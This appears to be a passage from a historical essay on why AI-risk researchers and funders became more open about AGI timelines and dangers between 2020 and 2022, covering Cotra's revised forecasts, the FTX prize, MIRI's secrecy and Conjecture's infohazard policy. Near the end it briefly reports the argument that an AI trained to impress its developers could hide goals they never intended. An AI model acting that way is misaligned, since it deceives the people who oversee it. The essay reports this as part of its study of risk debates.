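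Professional AI researchers changed their forecasts much less. One fire-alarm commenter was sure that a new survey of them would give an earlier date than the 2016 survey. When the research group AI Impacts published one later in 2022, the median forecast for human-level machine intelligence had moved only from 2061 to 2059.

### Alarm without numbers

On 19 April, Evan Gaensbauer (2022) asked *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*. He estimated that several hundred long-termists, people who give priority to humanity's distant future, had become convinced that AI was much closer than they used to think. He had read dozens of their opinions but wrote that "numbers are almost never provided". From the way people talked, he would not have been surprised if they meant 10 to 20 years, 5 to 10, or even two or three.

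The best reply, posted the next day, was a long list of forecasts, including the Metaculus medians, Shane Legg's even odds of AGI by 2030, and Demis Hassabis's prediction of 10 to 20 years. Yudkowsky's only contribution was an estimate of at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who put that chance below 8%, had mentioned in passing that he gave transformative AI about a 25% chance by 2040.

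The list answered Gaensbauer's question but supported his complaint. Most of the clear dates came from a website and two founders of DeepMind, not from the alarmed people he was asking about. His sample was informal, though, and some people had given numbers, including the fire-alarm author and a machine-learning researcher in the same thread who described how their view had changed over 15 years. The researcher had once expected AGI in 60 to 90 years, then in 40 to 60 after AlphaGo, and in 15 to 30 after GPT-2. By April 2022 they gave an 80% chance that it would take between 2 and 15 years, because models kept improving with scale and companies kept spending more. The spring releases had reinforced this view but had not caused it.

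### Cotra brings her dates forward

Cotra gave the most detailed answer in August by publishing new figures on LessWrong. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported them on the EA Forum on 3 August in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

| Probability of transformative AI | Reached by, in her 2020 view | Reached by, in her 2022 view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
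| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Ajeya Cotra now gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, up from 15%. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post about her new forecast wanted the title changed so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040.

Cotra wrote that she was recording gradual changes in her views over two years, not reacting to a sharp one. Most importantly, she had lowered the bar for what AI must be able to do. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do nearly everything a scientist working remotely can do. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because AI would then improve fast and soon be able to automate the rest of science. For example, if people would need ten years to build an artificial scientist, AI that made their research ten times faster would cut that to one year.

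AI research also looked easier to automate than other sciences. Her 2020 model gave a lot of weight to training on long tasks, because she thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. A programming system might not need to, because it could learn from the enormous amount of code people had already written. Programmers' reasoning is largely visible in their code, whereas much of a biologist's thinking never reaches the published paper. She therefore thought it more likely than before that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.

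She corrected some of her other assumptions. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She had also extended past trends in chips and algorithms without considering that profitable AI products would attract more research money, which would speed up those trends. Progress in deep learning hadn't stalled, and on some tests it had been faster than forecasters expected. She considered these last two points weaker evidence than the change in the bar.

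Chinchilla was one of the papers that had most excited forum users in the spring, but it pushed Cotra's forecast, the most careful of the year, toward later dates. She had estimated the size of a transformative model from the human brain, and DeepMind's result implied that a model of that size needs more training data, and so more computation, than she had assumed. One reader was baffled that discovering a better training method could make AGI come later, since anyone could still train models the old way. Another reader explained that Chinchilla's method takes more computation to train a model of a given size, but less to reach a given level of performance. The first reader still thought that an obviously useful discovery should not count as bad news for AI progress, and took this as a sign that Cotra relied too much on the comparison with the brain.

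Readers also questioned how Cotra's forecast changed over time. It rose only five percentage points between 2026 and 2030, from 10% to 15%, then 20 points in the next six years. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2030, her figures imply a chance of about 4% a year until 2036, 6% until 2040, and 2% after that. Cotra defended the later decline by arguing that companies were increasing their spending quickly because they had started from a low level. By the 2040s, she said, they would be spending tens of billions of dollars on a model and could not keep multiplying that. She had no similar explanation for the dip before 2030, and she warned that all the numbers were volatile.

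Another reader accepted that AI might take over the programmers' work but doubted that this would speed up research by that much. The reader argued that recent results on MATH and MMLU had come from fairly simple techniques and a lot of computing power, and that a company that replaced its researchers would have no more chips than before. This is a serious objection because her argument for a lower bar depends on the size of the speed-up.

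Cotra was unusually frank about social pressure on her timelines. For two years people had criticised them as too long and almost never as too short, though most economists and AI researchers would have called them too short. Short timelines also made her friends' decision to work on AI risk look wise. But a large revision would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a reason to move too slowly. She didn't know how these biases balanced out. She expected the new figures to make her "more forceful and less sheepish" when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy, which is much narrower than warning the general public.

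### A million dollars to change a forecast

The FTX Future Fund announced a contest in *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, posted on the EA Forum on 23 September 2022. The fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, and AI was one of its top priorities. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, wrote that its plans rested on several very difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined closely enough, so he published probabilities and offered prizes to anyone who could change them.

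| Claim | Published probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

According to a footnote, these probabilities were Beckstead's own and not necessarily his colleagues'. He described them as fair betting odds. A panel of forecasters with good track records could award some prizes independently, since sceptics might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to admit a mistake.

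Beckstead defined AGI by its economic effects, as any AI that would change the world as profoundly as having, for every human job, a program that could do it for $25 an hour or less. Karnofsky's PASTA would probably qualify, and so would AI that caused human extinction. A system that met the Metaculus criteria for weakly general AI could fall far short of this, so his estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 does not contradict the Metaculus median of around 2030. His estimate is much less compatible with Cotra's 50% by 2040, because her definition of transformative AI is close to his definition of AGI.

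He started with the 8% chance by 2036 that Karnofsky had also cited, and combined it with Cotra's work on computation and his own expectation that progress would slow later in the century. This gave a yearly probability about twice as high at the start as in 2100. If it starts at 1% and falls steadily to 0.5%, the total comes to about 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, which is consistent with his figures. Deep learning had impressed him enough that he could not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such short timelines had persuaded him much.

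The contest rules were clearer than most forum writers had been about what to publish and what to keep private. Beckstead invited entrants to publish forecasts and their reasons, but asked them not to publish concrete proposals for building AGI, or anything close. He would not reward work, however persuasive, if he thought making it public did more harm than good. Entrants worried about a draft could submit it privately or ask forum moderators to look at it. A commenter had suggested much the same division in reply to Taylor in 2019, and now a major funder was offering people money to follow it.

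Later that month a LessWrong user called porby published an essay titled "Why I think strong general AI is coming soon". Porby's median estimate was about 2030, far earlier than Beckstead's, and porby hoped the essay might win some of the money. Porby mainly argued that people had already reproduced a surprising amount of intelligence with very little effort, and that a little more effort would probably reproduce much more.

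One reader saved a copy of the essay in the Internet Archive so that porby couldn't take the prediction back, arguing that forecasters who are wrong should be held accountable for the harm they cause society. Porby was willing to lose bets and reputation, but thought that punishing people for publishing their reasoning would, at the extreme, mean "arresting seismologists". Porby had considered whether the essay could do harm, but saw little danger in giving testable arguments to readers who understood uncertainty, and had no plans to talk about impending doom on cable news.

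FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest closed. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest the next year, with $225,000 for six winners. It accepted any work first posted after the day Beckstead announced his contest.

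## Why did the restraint weaken?

Several events between 2020 and 2022 could have made people more willing to talk about AGI. OpenAI published strong evidence that language models improve predictably as they grow. MIRI gave up on its main line of secret research, and its leaders came to think that candid discussion would help. A former employee publicly criticised MIRI's secrecy. Funders who were spending heavily on AI risk needed to explain why. Some of these events can't explain the earlier texts, which came out before they happened.

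| Date | Possible causes | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2020 | OpenAI's scaling laws, then GPT-3 | |
| September 2020 | | Cotra's draft report |
| December 2020 | MIRI gives up on its main research | |
| March to September 2021 | | Kokotajlo's two posts, Karnofsky's series |
| October 2021 | Taylor's account of MIRI | |
| November and December 2021 | | MIRI's conversations, Yudkowsky's attack on Cotra's method |
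| 29 March 2022 | Chinchilla | |
| 1 April 2022 | | "Death with Dignity" |
| 4 April to 12 May 2022 | PaLM, SayCan, DALL-E 2, Gato | The fire-alarm post |
| 30 May to August 2022 | | *Six Dimensions*, "AGI Ruin", Cotra's new dates |

The models of spring 2022 came too late to have started the change, because the 2021 texts were already out. "Death with Dignity" appeared three days before PaLM. It came three days after Chinchilla, but Yudkowsky had already recommended dying with more dignity in the private chat of September 2021. The new models do explain the fire-alarm post, which cited them, and probably much of the drop in the Metaculus forecast. "AGI Ruin" came after most of them, but Yudkowsky had tried several times to write something like it.

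### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's errors fall smoothly as its developers use more computation to train it, a kind of regularity called a scaling law. They measured the errors by the "loss", which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The loss was roughly proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the amount of computation, provided the developers also enlarged the model and its training text by suitable amounts. Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much by about 29%.

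These gains look small, but the curve held as computation increased more than a millionfold. Anyone could use it to estimate how well a much larger model would predict text without having to build the model first. In May OpenAI described GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-2. It could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples, without specific training for those tasks. A scaling law forecasts only the loss, and nobody knew how low the loss had to be before a model could do a scientist's job, so the law couldn't be used to date AGI. But outsiders now had a public reason to expect bigger models to keep improving.

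If public evidence made people speak, the first to speak should have been outsiders with no secrets to keep, arguing from published results. Kokotajlo fits this well. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, asked him how he had made the predictions in his 2021 story. He answered that he had thought through the implications of existing technology. Developers can take a model that predicts text well and train it to be a chatbot. They can then train the chatbot to write notes to itself while working out an answer, and have several such models check each other's work. He projected the models' growth by extending trends that Cotra had studied.

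Kokotajlo gave this explanation five years later, when he knew how the story had turned out, and he admitted to some luck with the exact years. He has also recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic told him the story seemed about right. If his memory is accurate, he had used public evidence to reach roughly the same view that insiders already held.

A LessWrong discussion from October 2021 shows how some people saw the question at the time. A reader asked whether anybody would defend the idea that discussing timelines there could bring AGI closer. One commenter partly defended it, saying they thought talk of short timelines had encouraged the research on scaling laws, which had encouraged OpenAI to build bigger models quickly. They did not think the effect was huge, and guessed that the benefits of public discussion were larger. Somebody replied that this worry made sense in 2017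 but not in 2021, because "the horse has left the barn". They argued that a company leader who had ignored GPT-2, GPT-3 and everything OpenAI had written about scaling would hardly change course because of one more forum post.

The commenter who had defended the worry wasn't convinced, because most AI companies did not yet take scaling seriously in 2021 and a good argument might still persuade people. Another participant described an idea they had kept to themselves. Around 2014 they had noticed that a song, plotted by its frequencies, is basically an image, so programs that restyle pictures could probably restyle music. The first similar paper they knew of came out in 2018. They couldn't tell whether posting the idea in 2014 would have made it appear sooner.

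The person who thought it was too late for restraint suggested a rule for deciding what to publish, under which an ordinary LessWrong user could safely post a forecast without the reasoning behind it. Sharing the reasoning was a problem only if it relied on an obscure line of research or offered new evidence for one that few people accepted. By this rule, GPT-3 had made it much safer to discuss scaling, but someone with a less familiar idea still had a reason to keep quiet. The fire-alarm author gave a similar reason six months later.

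GPT-3 explains the other writers' openness less well. Cotra's long study came out less than four months after GPT-3, so she had almost certainly begun it before then. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected AGI to resemble MuZero more than GPT-3. A more recent MIRI employee has written, from hearsay, that people there long believed that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite others and make them go faster. According to this employee, many at MIRI have since concluded that AI attracts so much money and attention that silence can no longer help. This is the horse argument again, but the employee was explaining MIRI's appeals to the general public after ChatGPT, and did not say when the opinion had changed.

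### MIRI gives up on its main research

On 21 December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the main project MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI had been trying to find a new foundation for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train neural networks. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. He was unsure whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that the work was going too slowly. Soares thought alignment researchers had a deadline, and that a project too slow to meet it was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed.

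The failure of MIRI's secret research does not seem enough to explain why it began to talk. MIRI had less to protect, but it did not behave as if its secrets had lost their value. Some of its staff were still trying to rescue the failed project, Soares still had some hope in the underlying theory, and most of MIRI's other research also remained secret by default. MIRI listed three possible strategies: housing a wider variety of approaches to alignment, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying over ideas from the old one. None of these research plans involved telling more people what MIRI believed about AGI.

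The failure probably mattered more because it gave Soares and Yudkowsky time to write, as Bensinger said in May 2022. A later strategy update supports this. In it, MIRI (2024) recalled spending 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, supporting its older research on a smaller scale, talking with other people who worked on AI risk, and writing up its background views. MIRI had just made communication a priority when it published the update, so it may have overstated the importance of the earlier writing. Still, the dates fit, since MIRI published the first of its long conversations eleven months after announcing the failure, a plausible gap for people who had first looked for another research project.

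This explanation applies only to MIRI, however. Karnofsky and Kokotajlo worked elsewhere, and neither was recovering from a failed research programme when he began publishing.

### Why candour came to look useful

In his April 2022 comment on "Death with Dignity", Bensinger said he didn't know exactly why Yudkowsky had written the post then. He guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually gone from very gloomy to even gloomier, and had become less confident about which practical steps would most reduce the danger. He thought this had led them to believe humanity was more likely to survive if the community had "much more candid and honest conversations" and produced more people who thought clearly about the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed the comment before he posted it, so it is the closest thing to an explanation from the people who made the decision.

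Someone with a good plan may lose by explaining it, because rivals can copy it or critics can obstruct it, but someone without a plan needs other people's ideas, and others can't help much without knowing what has already failed and why. Bensinger made this more explicit in May. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares would be most likely to find a direction they liked if hundreds of people tried hundreds of different approaches and much of the field then moved to whichever worked best. He said MIRI had always considered it plausible that more open discussion would help, but now thought it more likely.

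A MIRI employee gave another reason in an EA Forum debate about whether to show draft criticisms to AI companies before posting them. The employee argued that heavy editing tends to replace an author's real reasons with more respectable ones. Heavily edited documents also tend to reflect what a whole group finds acceptable, so readers may count the same opinion several times, or think an opinion is widespread when hardly anyone holds it. The employee wanted forum posts to be more like conversations between colleagues at an academic conference. This is a remedy for the information cascade Pace had described in 2019, because people who see each other's actual reasoning can tell how much of it is independent.

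The other party to the debate doubted that blunt posts from prominent people encouraged anyone else to be open. They argued that a famous person's criticism carries weight even when it is mistaken, and can intimidate less established people who disagree. They would rather have seen more theory from MIRI than more dialogues. Bensinger's explanation depends on junior researchers feeling free to contradict well-known pessimists, which they may not feel even in a culture where those pessimists speak freely.

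MIRI's thinking had begun to change well before Bensinger described it. When Yudkowsky opened the private chat in early September 2021, he told the participants that MIRI might publish parts of it and asked them to post only their own thoughts, not what they imagined somebody else might think. He evidently wanted candour by then, though only from invited guests who would remain anonymous.

When Bensinger explained why MIRI wanted the community to talk honestly, he gave machine-learning researchers and academic scientists as examples of people this should help to understand the situation. He did not mention voters or politicians. MIRI has since confirmed that it had aimed its earlier outreach mostly at technical audiences, and dates its turn towards policymakers and the general public to 2023. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) also dates the end of its focus on technical research to about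 2022.

### Taylor's account of MIRI

In October 2021, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) described the secrecy in more detail than Taylor had in 2019. She had been a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017. Like Pace, she remembered the January 2017 conference as a turning point. Another attendee spoke of a "short timelines bug" going around, and a prominent researcher, whom Taylor did not name, was apparently persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR were among those whose timelines shortened.

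Taylor says MIRI then became much more secretive. It told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, so that no one would have to reveal that they were on a secret project. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor disagreed with her colleagues about how soon AGI would come, and people tried hard to change her mind. They told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract.

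Taylor had also wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. Somebody discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about this among rationalists, as LessWrong's users often call themselves, would make AI come sooner. Her 2019 essay had mentioned pressure not to publish technical arguments, but this pressure applied to a forecast. The race argument was an odd one to use against Taylor, who doubted that AGI was near and so seems unlikely to have set off a race. She also pointed out that people who can't discuss the limits on what they may say can't challenge those limits.

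Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. But he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him. For example, she wrote that he often talked of a plan that "we" must carry out to save the future. He said that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and that he had offered the plan as his best concrete idea, though without much confidence that it would work. He had hesitated to reply in case people concluded that anyone who criticised a former employer would have to argue with it in public. In his reply, he did not dispute her account of the discouraged blog post.

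Other readers defended the rules. One pointed out that government agencies and military contractors routinely forbid staff to discuss projects with colleagues who don't need to know about them. Taylor answered that MIRI's rule hid only who was working on something secret. An outsider could learn almost nothing about AI from that, and MIRI could have let people admit they had a secret project without saying what it was. Another reader had the impression that many researchers liked the silence because it was simpler than keeping track of what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory. A preference for simplicity could still explain why people kept quiet about things that no rule covered, such as when they expected AGI.

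Taylor's post is valuable evidence about the restraint, but it can't have started MIRI's change of course. Yudkowsky had raised the possibility of publishing the September chat more than a month before the post appeared, and Bensinger did not include criticism among the reasons he gave. Kokotajlo and Karnofsky had also finished publishing their 2021 texts by then. Taylor's 2019 essay and the complaints that followed were early enough to have influenced all of them, but none of them is known to have credited her. The month before MIRI published the chat, a commenter on her new post defended it against the charge of being an advocacy group, saying that it "basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years".

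### What funders needed to explain

A funder that spends large sums on an unusual cause has to explain why to applicants, critics and its own staff. If this need drove the new openness, the earliest and clearest texts should have come from funders. Karnofsky's series fits this explanation, since he wanted critics and recruits. But neither he nor Cotra argued for short timelines.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (December 2025) accused Open Philanthropy of promoting overly long AI timelines and overly low estimates of the danger before ChatGPT, at the expense of more accurate views. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces that there may be a 10% chance of the ship going down within the week while somebody else is calling people to the lifeboats. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Cotra's timelines and Carlsmith's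 risk estimate, then about 5%, represented the views that would decide whether MIRI received money. He was writing with hindsight and as an outsider, and he asked insiders to correct him.

One respondent remembered a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI or worked closely with. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that nobody repeat this. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. This is nearly identical to the race argument, and it suggests that some people close to a major funder were more worried than its publications implied. But it is one person's memory of an event seven years earlier, and the person gave no names.

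A researcher who had worked at CHAI, a Berkeley centre funded by Open Philanthropy, described the funder differently. The researcher agreed, partly from private information, that around 2020 its median forecast for AGI was about 30 years away and its estimate of the risk from AI was about 10%. But they thought it had published its reports to improve the discussion, not to promote a conclusion. They said its staff even avoided sharing their views with grantees. While at CHAI, the researcher had once asked a staff member for an opinion and got no answer, because the person didn't want grantees to adjust their own views to match. Funders therefore had a reason to stay silent that was unrelated to concern about helping anyone build AGI.

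The participants also discussed a report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy that implied much earlier dates than Cotra's and came out about two months after ChatGPT. There is good reason to think the delay was due to ordinary thoroughness, and that Open Philanthropy was not holding the report back until short timelines became respectable. Someone who had helped to build the model said that its basic argument had been in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021, and that Davidson had spent the next year adding features, answering criticism and testing the results. The researcher from CHAI added that a large organisation with a policy of suppressing such reports could hardly have noticed the change in opinion, reversed the policy and finished the report in two months. Other forecasts may also have gone unpublished for reasons other than secrecy.

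The need for recruits helps to explain both Karnofsky's series and MIRI's posts, although Karnofsky wanted people with many kinds of skill and MIRI mainly wanted people with new ideas. Bensinger said in 2022 that MIRI would consider it crazy not to fund anyone whose alignment ideas had a shred of hope in them. MIRI was short of such people, and publishing its views was one way to look for them. Fundraising is a poor explanation for MIRI's posts. By December 2020 MIRI had received about $4.4 million from Open Philanthropy that year and roughly $2 million from others, and it decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser because its plans were unsettled.

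### Greater frankness or changed forecasts?

A researcher may hold an alarming forecast for years before making it public. Suppose she announces in 2022 that there are even odds of AGI by 2032. If she has privately thought so since 2017, she has become franker, but if she would have said 2045 in 2017, she has changed her forecast. Telling which happened requires evidence of what she believed earlier.

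The clearest evidence comes from people who had published forecasts all along. Karnofsky's forecast for 2036 hardly moved between 2016 and 2021, but he explained it far more fully, so he had become franker. Cotra had already published her assumptions in 2020, so when she moved her dates earlier in 2022, her forecast had changed.

MIRI published opinions it had previously kept private, but its leaders had also become more pessimistic. Yudkowsky's harsh opinions of AI companies in *Six Dimensions* were more than four years old when MIRI published them. But the document contains no date for AGI, and Bensinger said that Yudkowsky and Soares had grown gloomier about humanity's chances over the years. Readers of "Death with Dignity" could not have known how much of its despair was new.

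MIRI's timelines are harder to reconstruct. MIRI lists the claim that smarter-than-human AI would arrive "soon" among the main points it tried to communicate in 2021 and 2022. In a footnote, it explains that "soon" means AGI could well be only a few years away and no longer seems likely to be 30 or more years away, and cites a poll of most of its researchers, who gave a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6, with one person at 52. But MIRI took the poll in autumn 2023, after GPT-4, and published nothing so specific in 2021 or 2022. The poll's median points to 2032, whereas in 2017 MIRI's senior staff gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. The groups and questions were different, but the comparison suggests that timelines at MIRI shortened.

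Shorter timelines can make people more secretive. In 2017, by Taylor's account, MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner and became more secretive as a result. But the effect might reverse as timelines become very short. Soares had argued in 2018 that secrecy matters less if AGI is very close. A leaked idea then has less time to do harm, and a slow research project has less time to succeed. Someone who expects AGI in 20 years might therefore guard their ideas, while someone who expects it in five might ask for help. If something like this happened at MIRI, shorter timelines were one cause of the greater frankness.

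Recollections from 2025 leave little doubt that some people had held back what they believed. Soares wrote in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that he had for "a few years now" been urging people to say what they really thought. He argued that listeners take the danger more seriously when the speaker doesn't seem ashamed of believing in it. A LessWrong moderator who recommended the essay regretted having sometimes been too cautious about sharing their own views, and partly blamed the community's frequent advice to be careful. Another reader had the impression that Soares hadn't always been so sure about speaking out, and wished he would explain when and why he had changed his mind.

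Some people also became less free to speak during these years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he published *What 2026 looks like*. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, he could not speculate as freely in public while he worked there. An outsider counting his posts might have thought he had lost interest in the subject or become less worried.

The person who remembered the confidential talk of 2018 wished that people who can't publish a belief would more often publish a hash of it. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text, but if the author later reveals the text, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same string. A researcher who had posted a hash of her AGI forecast in 2017 could have shown in 2022 whether she had changed her mind, without revealing the forecast before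 then. She would have had to add random characters to the text before hashing it, because otherwise someone could have hashed one year after another until the strings matched.

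## How far had the openness reached when ChatGPT appeared?

By November 2022, a LessWrong reader could learn when Cotra and Karnofsky expected transformative AI, and why Yudkowsky expected AGI to kill everyone. They would have found much less about how to build AGI, because many of the people who had become frank about the danger still wanted to keep technical ideas secret. Most newspaper readers had probably never seen any of these forecasts.

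### Technical ideas stayed secret

The fire-alarm post in April left out why the new papers were so alarming, because an explanation might have given readers a research plan. On 29 July the alignment company Conjecture published rules for this kind of caution. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) requires staff to label every project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, and only certain groups, such as the staff of another alignment organisation, may know about a private one. Anyone who deliberately leaks information loses their job, however senior.

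Conjecture wanted to avoid speeding up the arrival of AGI, so staff could not reveal code or theories that make networks train faster. They also couldn't tell outsiders that Conjecture was using, or merely interested in, a technique others had already published, since this might draw attention to it. A MIRI employee had used the Space Shuttle to illustrate the same danger in 2019.

Conjecture used arithmetic to explain why it wouldn't share every secret with everyone. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the secrets, and they act independently, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and Conjecture would normally agree. Making a private project public was harder, because everyone working on it had to agree, and so did a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was still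 recruiting the outsiders, and gave Yudkowsky and Christiano as examples of people it was considering.

Unlike MIRI in Taylor's account, Conjecture let staff admit to having a secret project, although it preferred that nobody know more than they needed to. Staff who were asked directly were to admit that they were hiding some things as a matter of policy, and explain why. The policy covered only information that could help someone build AGI, not information that was just embarrassing, so employees could apparently have published a forecast of when AGI would arrive, but not an idea for reaching it sooner. Conjecture was open about its own timelines, writing in the same document, "We are not many years off from AGI".

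Some alignment researchers had wanted rules like these for a while. Vanessa Kosoy called for an AI infohazard policy in a September 2020 post, which is listed in LessWrong's *Information Hazards* index. Kosoy, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Kokotajlo later commented on Conjecture's draft.

In the private chat of September 2021, Yudkowsky had described the time left before AGI as a common resource that AI researchers use up by publishing. A researcher uses up a little by announcing a result, more by describing the method in a paper, and more still by releasing the code or the trained model. Each step brings the researcher more prestige and better pay, while everyone loses the time.

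Yudkowsky didn't expect researchers to act against their own interests, so he wanted AI companies, and DeepMind in particular, to reward people as well for results they kept secret as for results they published. He also wanted small groups to hide their work from the rest of the company, because he expected that if 150 people knew an idea, some of them would mention it to outsiders over a beer. He thought companies had to start keeping secrets early. If a company waited until its system was obviously going to become AGI, nearly everything a rival needed would already be published, and the rival might catch up in three months.

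MIRI's leaders still wanted this kind of secrecy in late 2022. Bensinger, writing up Soares's opinions, argued that AI companies should pause research that makes AI more powerful, or at least stop publishing it. Soares objected to announcing that something can be done, even if the method stays secret. A reader pointed out that knowing something is possible is often the first step towards working out how to do it, and Bensinger agreed that this knowledge could speed other people up a lot.

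In the same post, Bensinger said he and Soares were happy that conversations about AGI had recently become more honest. They praised OpenAI for publishing its plans, because this lets outsiders find mistakes in them. MIRI therefore wanted people to publish more of their beliefs and plans, but fewer of their methods.

### Who was reading

By early autumn 2022, people were writing far more about AI on LessWrong than they had in 2021. A member of the team that runs the site described the change in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022). During 2021, none of LessWrong's six main topics had accounted for more than 30% of posts. In April 2022 the number of AI posts jumped while most other topics stayed level, and since then the front page had often contained almost nothing but AI posts. The writer thought that PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Yudkowsky's two posts had shocked people into thinking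 and writing about AI. Training programmes had also begun to produce new full-time alignment researchers. One of Yudkowsky's posts, "Death with Dignity", has 546 comments, according to LessWrong's index.

The site's team worried that people with other things to contribute would see only AI and leave. One reader had given up on nearly all the AI posts because they rarely cited earlier work and it was hard to tell whether they contained anything new. Another, who lived in a rural area and had no technical background, had hidden the topic because it caused them severe anxiety, and was close to blocking the site. The team responded by promoting older posts about reasoning.

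This was still a small audience compared with a newspaper's. According to a reply to *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*, LessWrong's weekly readership in 2024 was about 40,000 people who didn't log in, 4,000 who did, and 400 who commented. The 2022 figures may have been quite different. AI safety became the most common topic on the EA Forum only in March 2023.

Many professional AI researchers were still not talking openly about near-term AGI when ChatGPT appeared. Bensinger complained in 2022 that when they became worried about AGI, they usually didn't tell their colleagues, because the subject sounded like science fiction and others might take it as an attack on the field. They had an incentive to talk up AI to make their work sound important, but also to play it down so that they sounded serious. Another explanation came from someone with experience at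 a large technology company, who said people there found it so hard to make their models do anything useful that they couldn't imagine one improving itself.

### Two halves of the story in the press

Newspapers wrote about language models in 2022, but often asked different questions. In April, the New York Times published Johnson and Iziev's (2022) *A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?* That summer, Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient. Metz (2022) suggested in *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* that many people in the field struggle to tell what is real from what they want to be real.

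Cotra's new forecast reached a general audience about three weeks after she posted it. On 24 August, the technology columnist Roose reported in the New York Times that she now gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036 (*We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, 2022). He linked to her LessWrong post and quoted her as saying that AI could change things soon, "and that could be really scary". He also wrote that many experts now thought major changes were "right around the corner".

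Roose's account left out much of Cotra's meaning. He explained transformative AI as AI that could, for example, eliminate most white-collar jobs, whereas her definition concerned economic growth. He attributed her revision to the rapid improvement of systems like GPT-3, which was not her main reason. He described mostly familiar harms, such as propaganda and bots that pass for people. He didn't explain why an AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and he told politicians they needn't stoke fears of an "A.I. apocalypse".

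Karpf found even this too excited, and replied the same day in *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype*. He thought technology journalists had been convinced since DALL-E 2 that the future was about to arrive. But he conceded that AI companies, unlike the promoters of the metaverse, had real achievements to show.

In November, *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (Piper, 2022) explained the danger to readers of the news site Vox. Piper wrote that developers had improved their systems mainly by making them bigger, often without understanding why they worked. Citing Cotra, she argued that companies might train a system to impress them without changing what it was really trying to do. She used an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to show how this could end in disaster. If a system's objective covers only some of the things people care about, it may push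 everything else to extremes, and could poison the atmosphere if that helped it reach its goal.

In Vox, Piper reported that 48% of the researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. She gave no date for AGI, leaving out both the same survey's median date for human-level machine intelligence and Cotra's forecast. The Times had given its readers a date but had not told them about the danger.

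In *New AI risk intro from Vox*, an EA Forum user called Piper's article one of the best introductions for people who know little about AI, and noted that a quarter of the researchers surveyed had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. The user had found the article only several weeks after it came out, so even people who followed the subject could miss it.

### Believing in the power but not the danger

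Supporters of the race argument worried about publicity like Roose's column, which told people that AI might soon be very powerful but not why it might be hard to control. A commenter had raised this worry in the fire-alarm discussion in April 2022. Karnofsky (2023) explained it more fully in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* the following January, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out.

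Karnofsky imagined someone trying to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it hastily would be dangerous. The conversation starts with AI's power, because the friend won't care about the danger without first believing AI could be that powerful. But the power is also easier to understand than the danger, so the friend accepts that part, stops listening, and rushes off to make sure the right country builds AI first.

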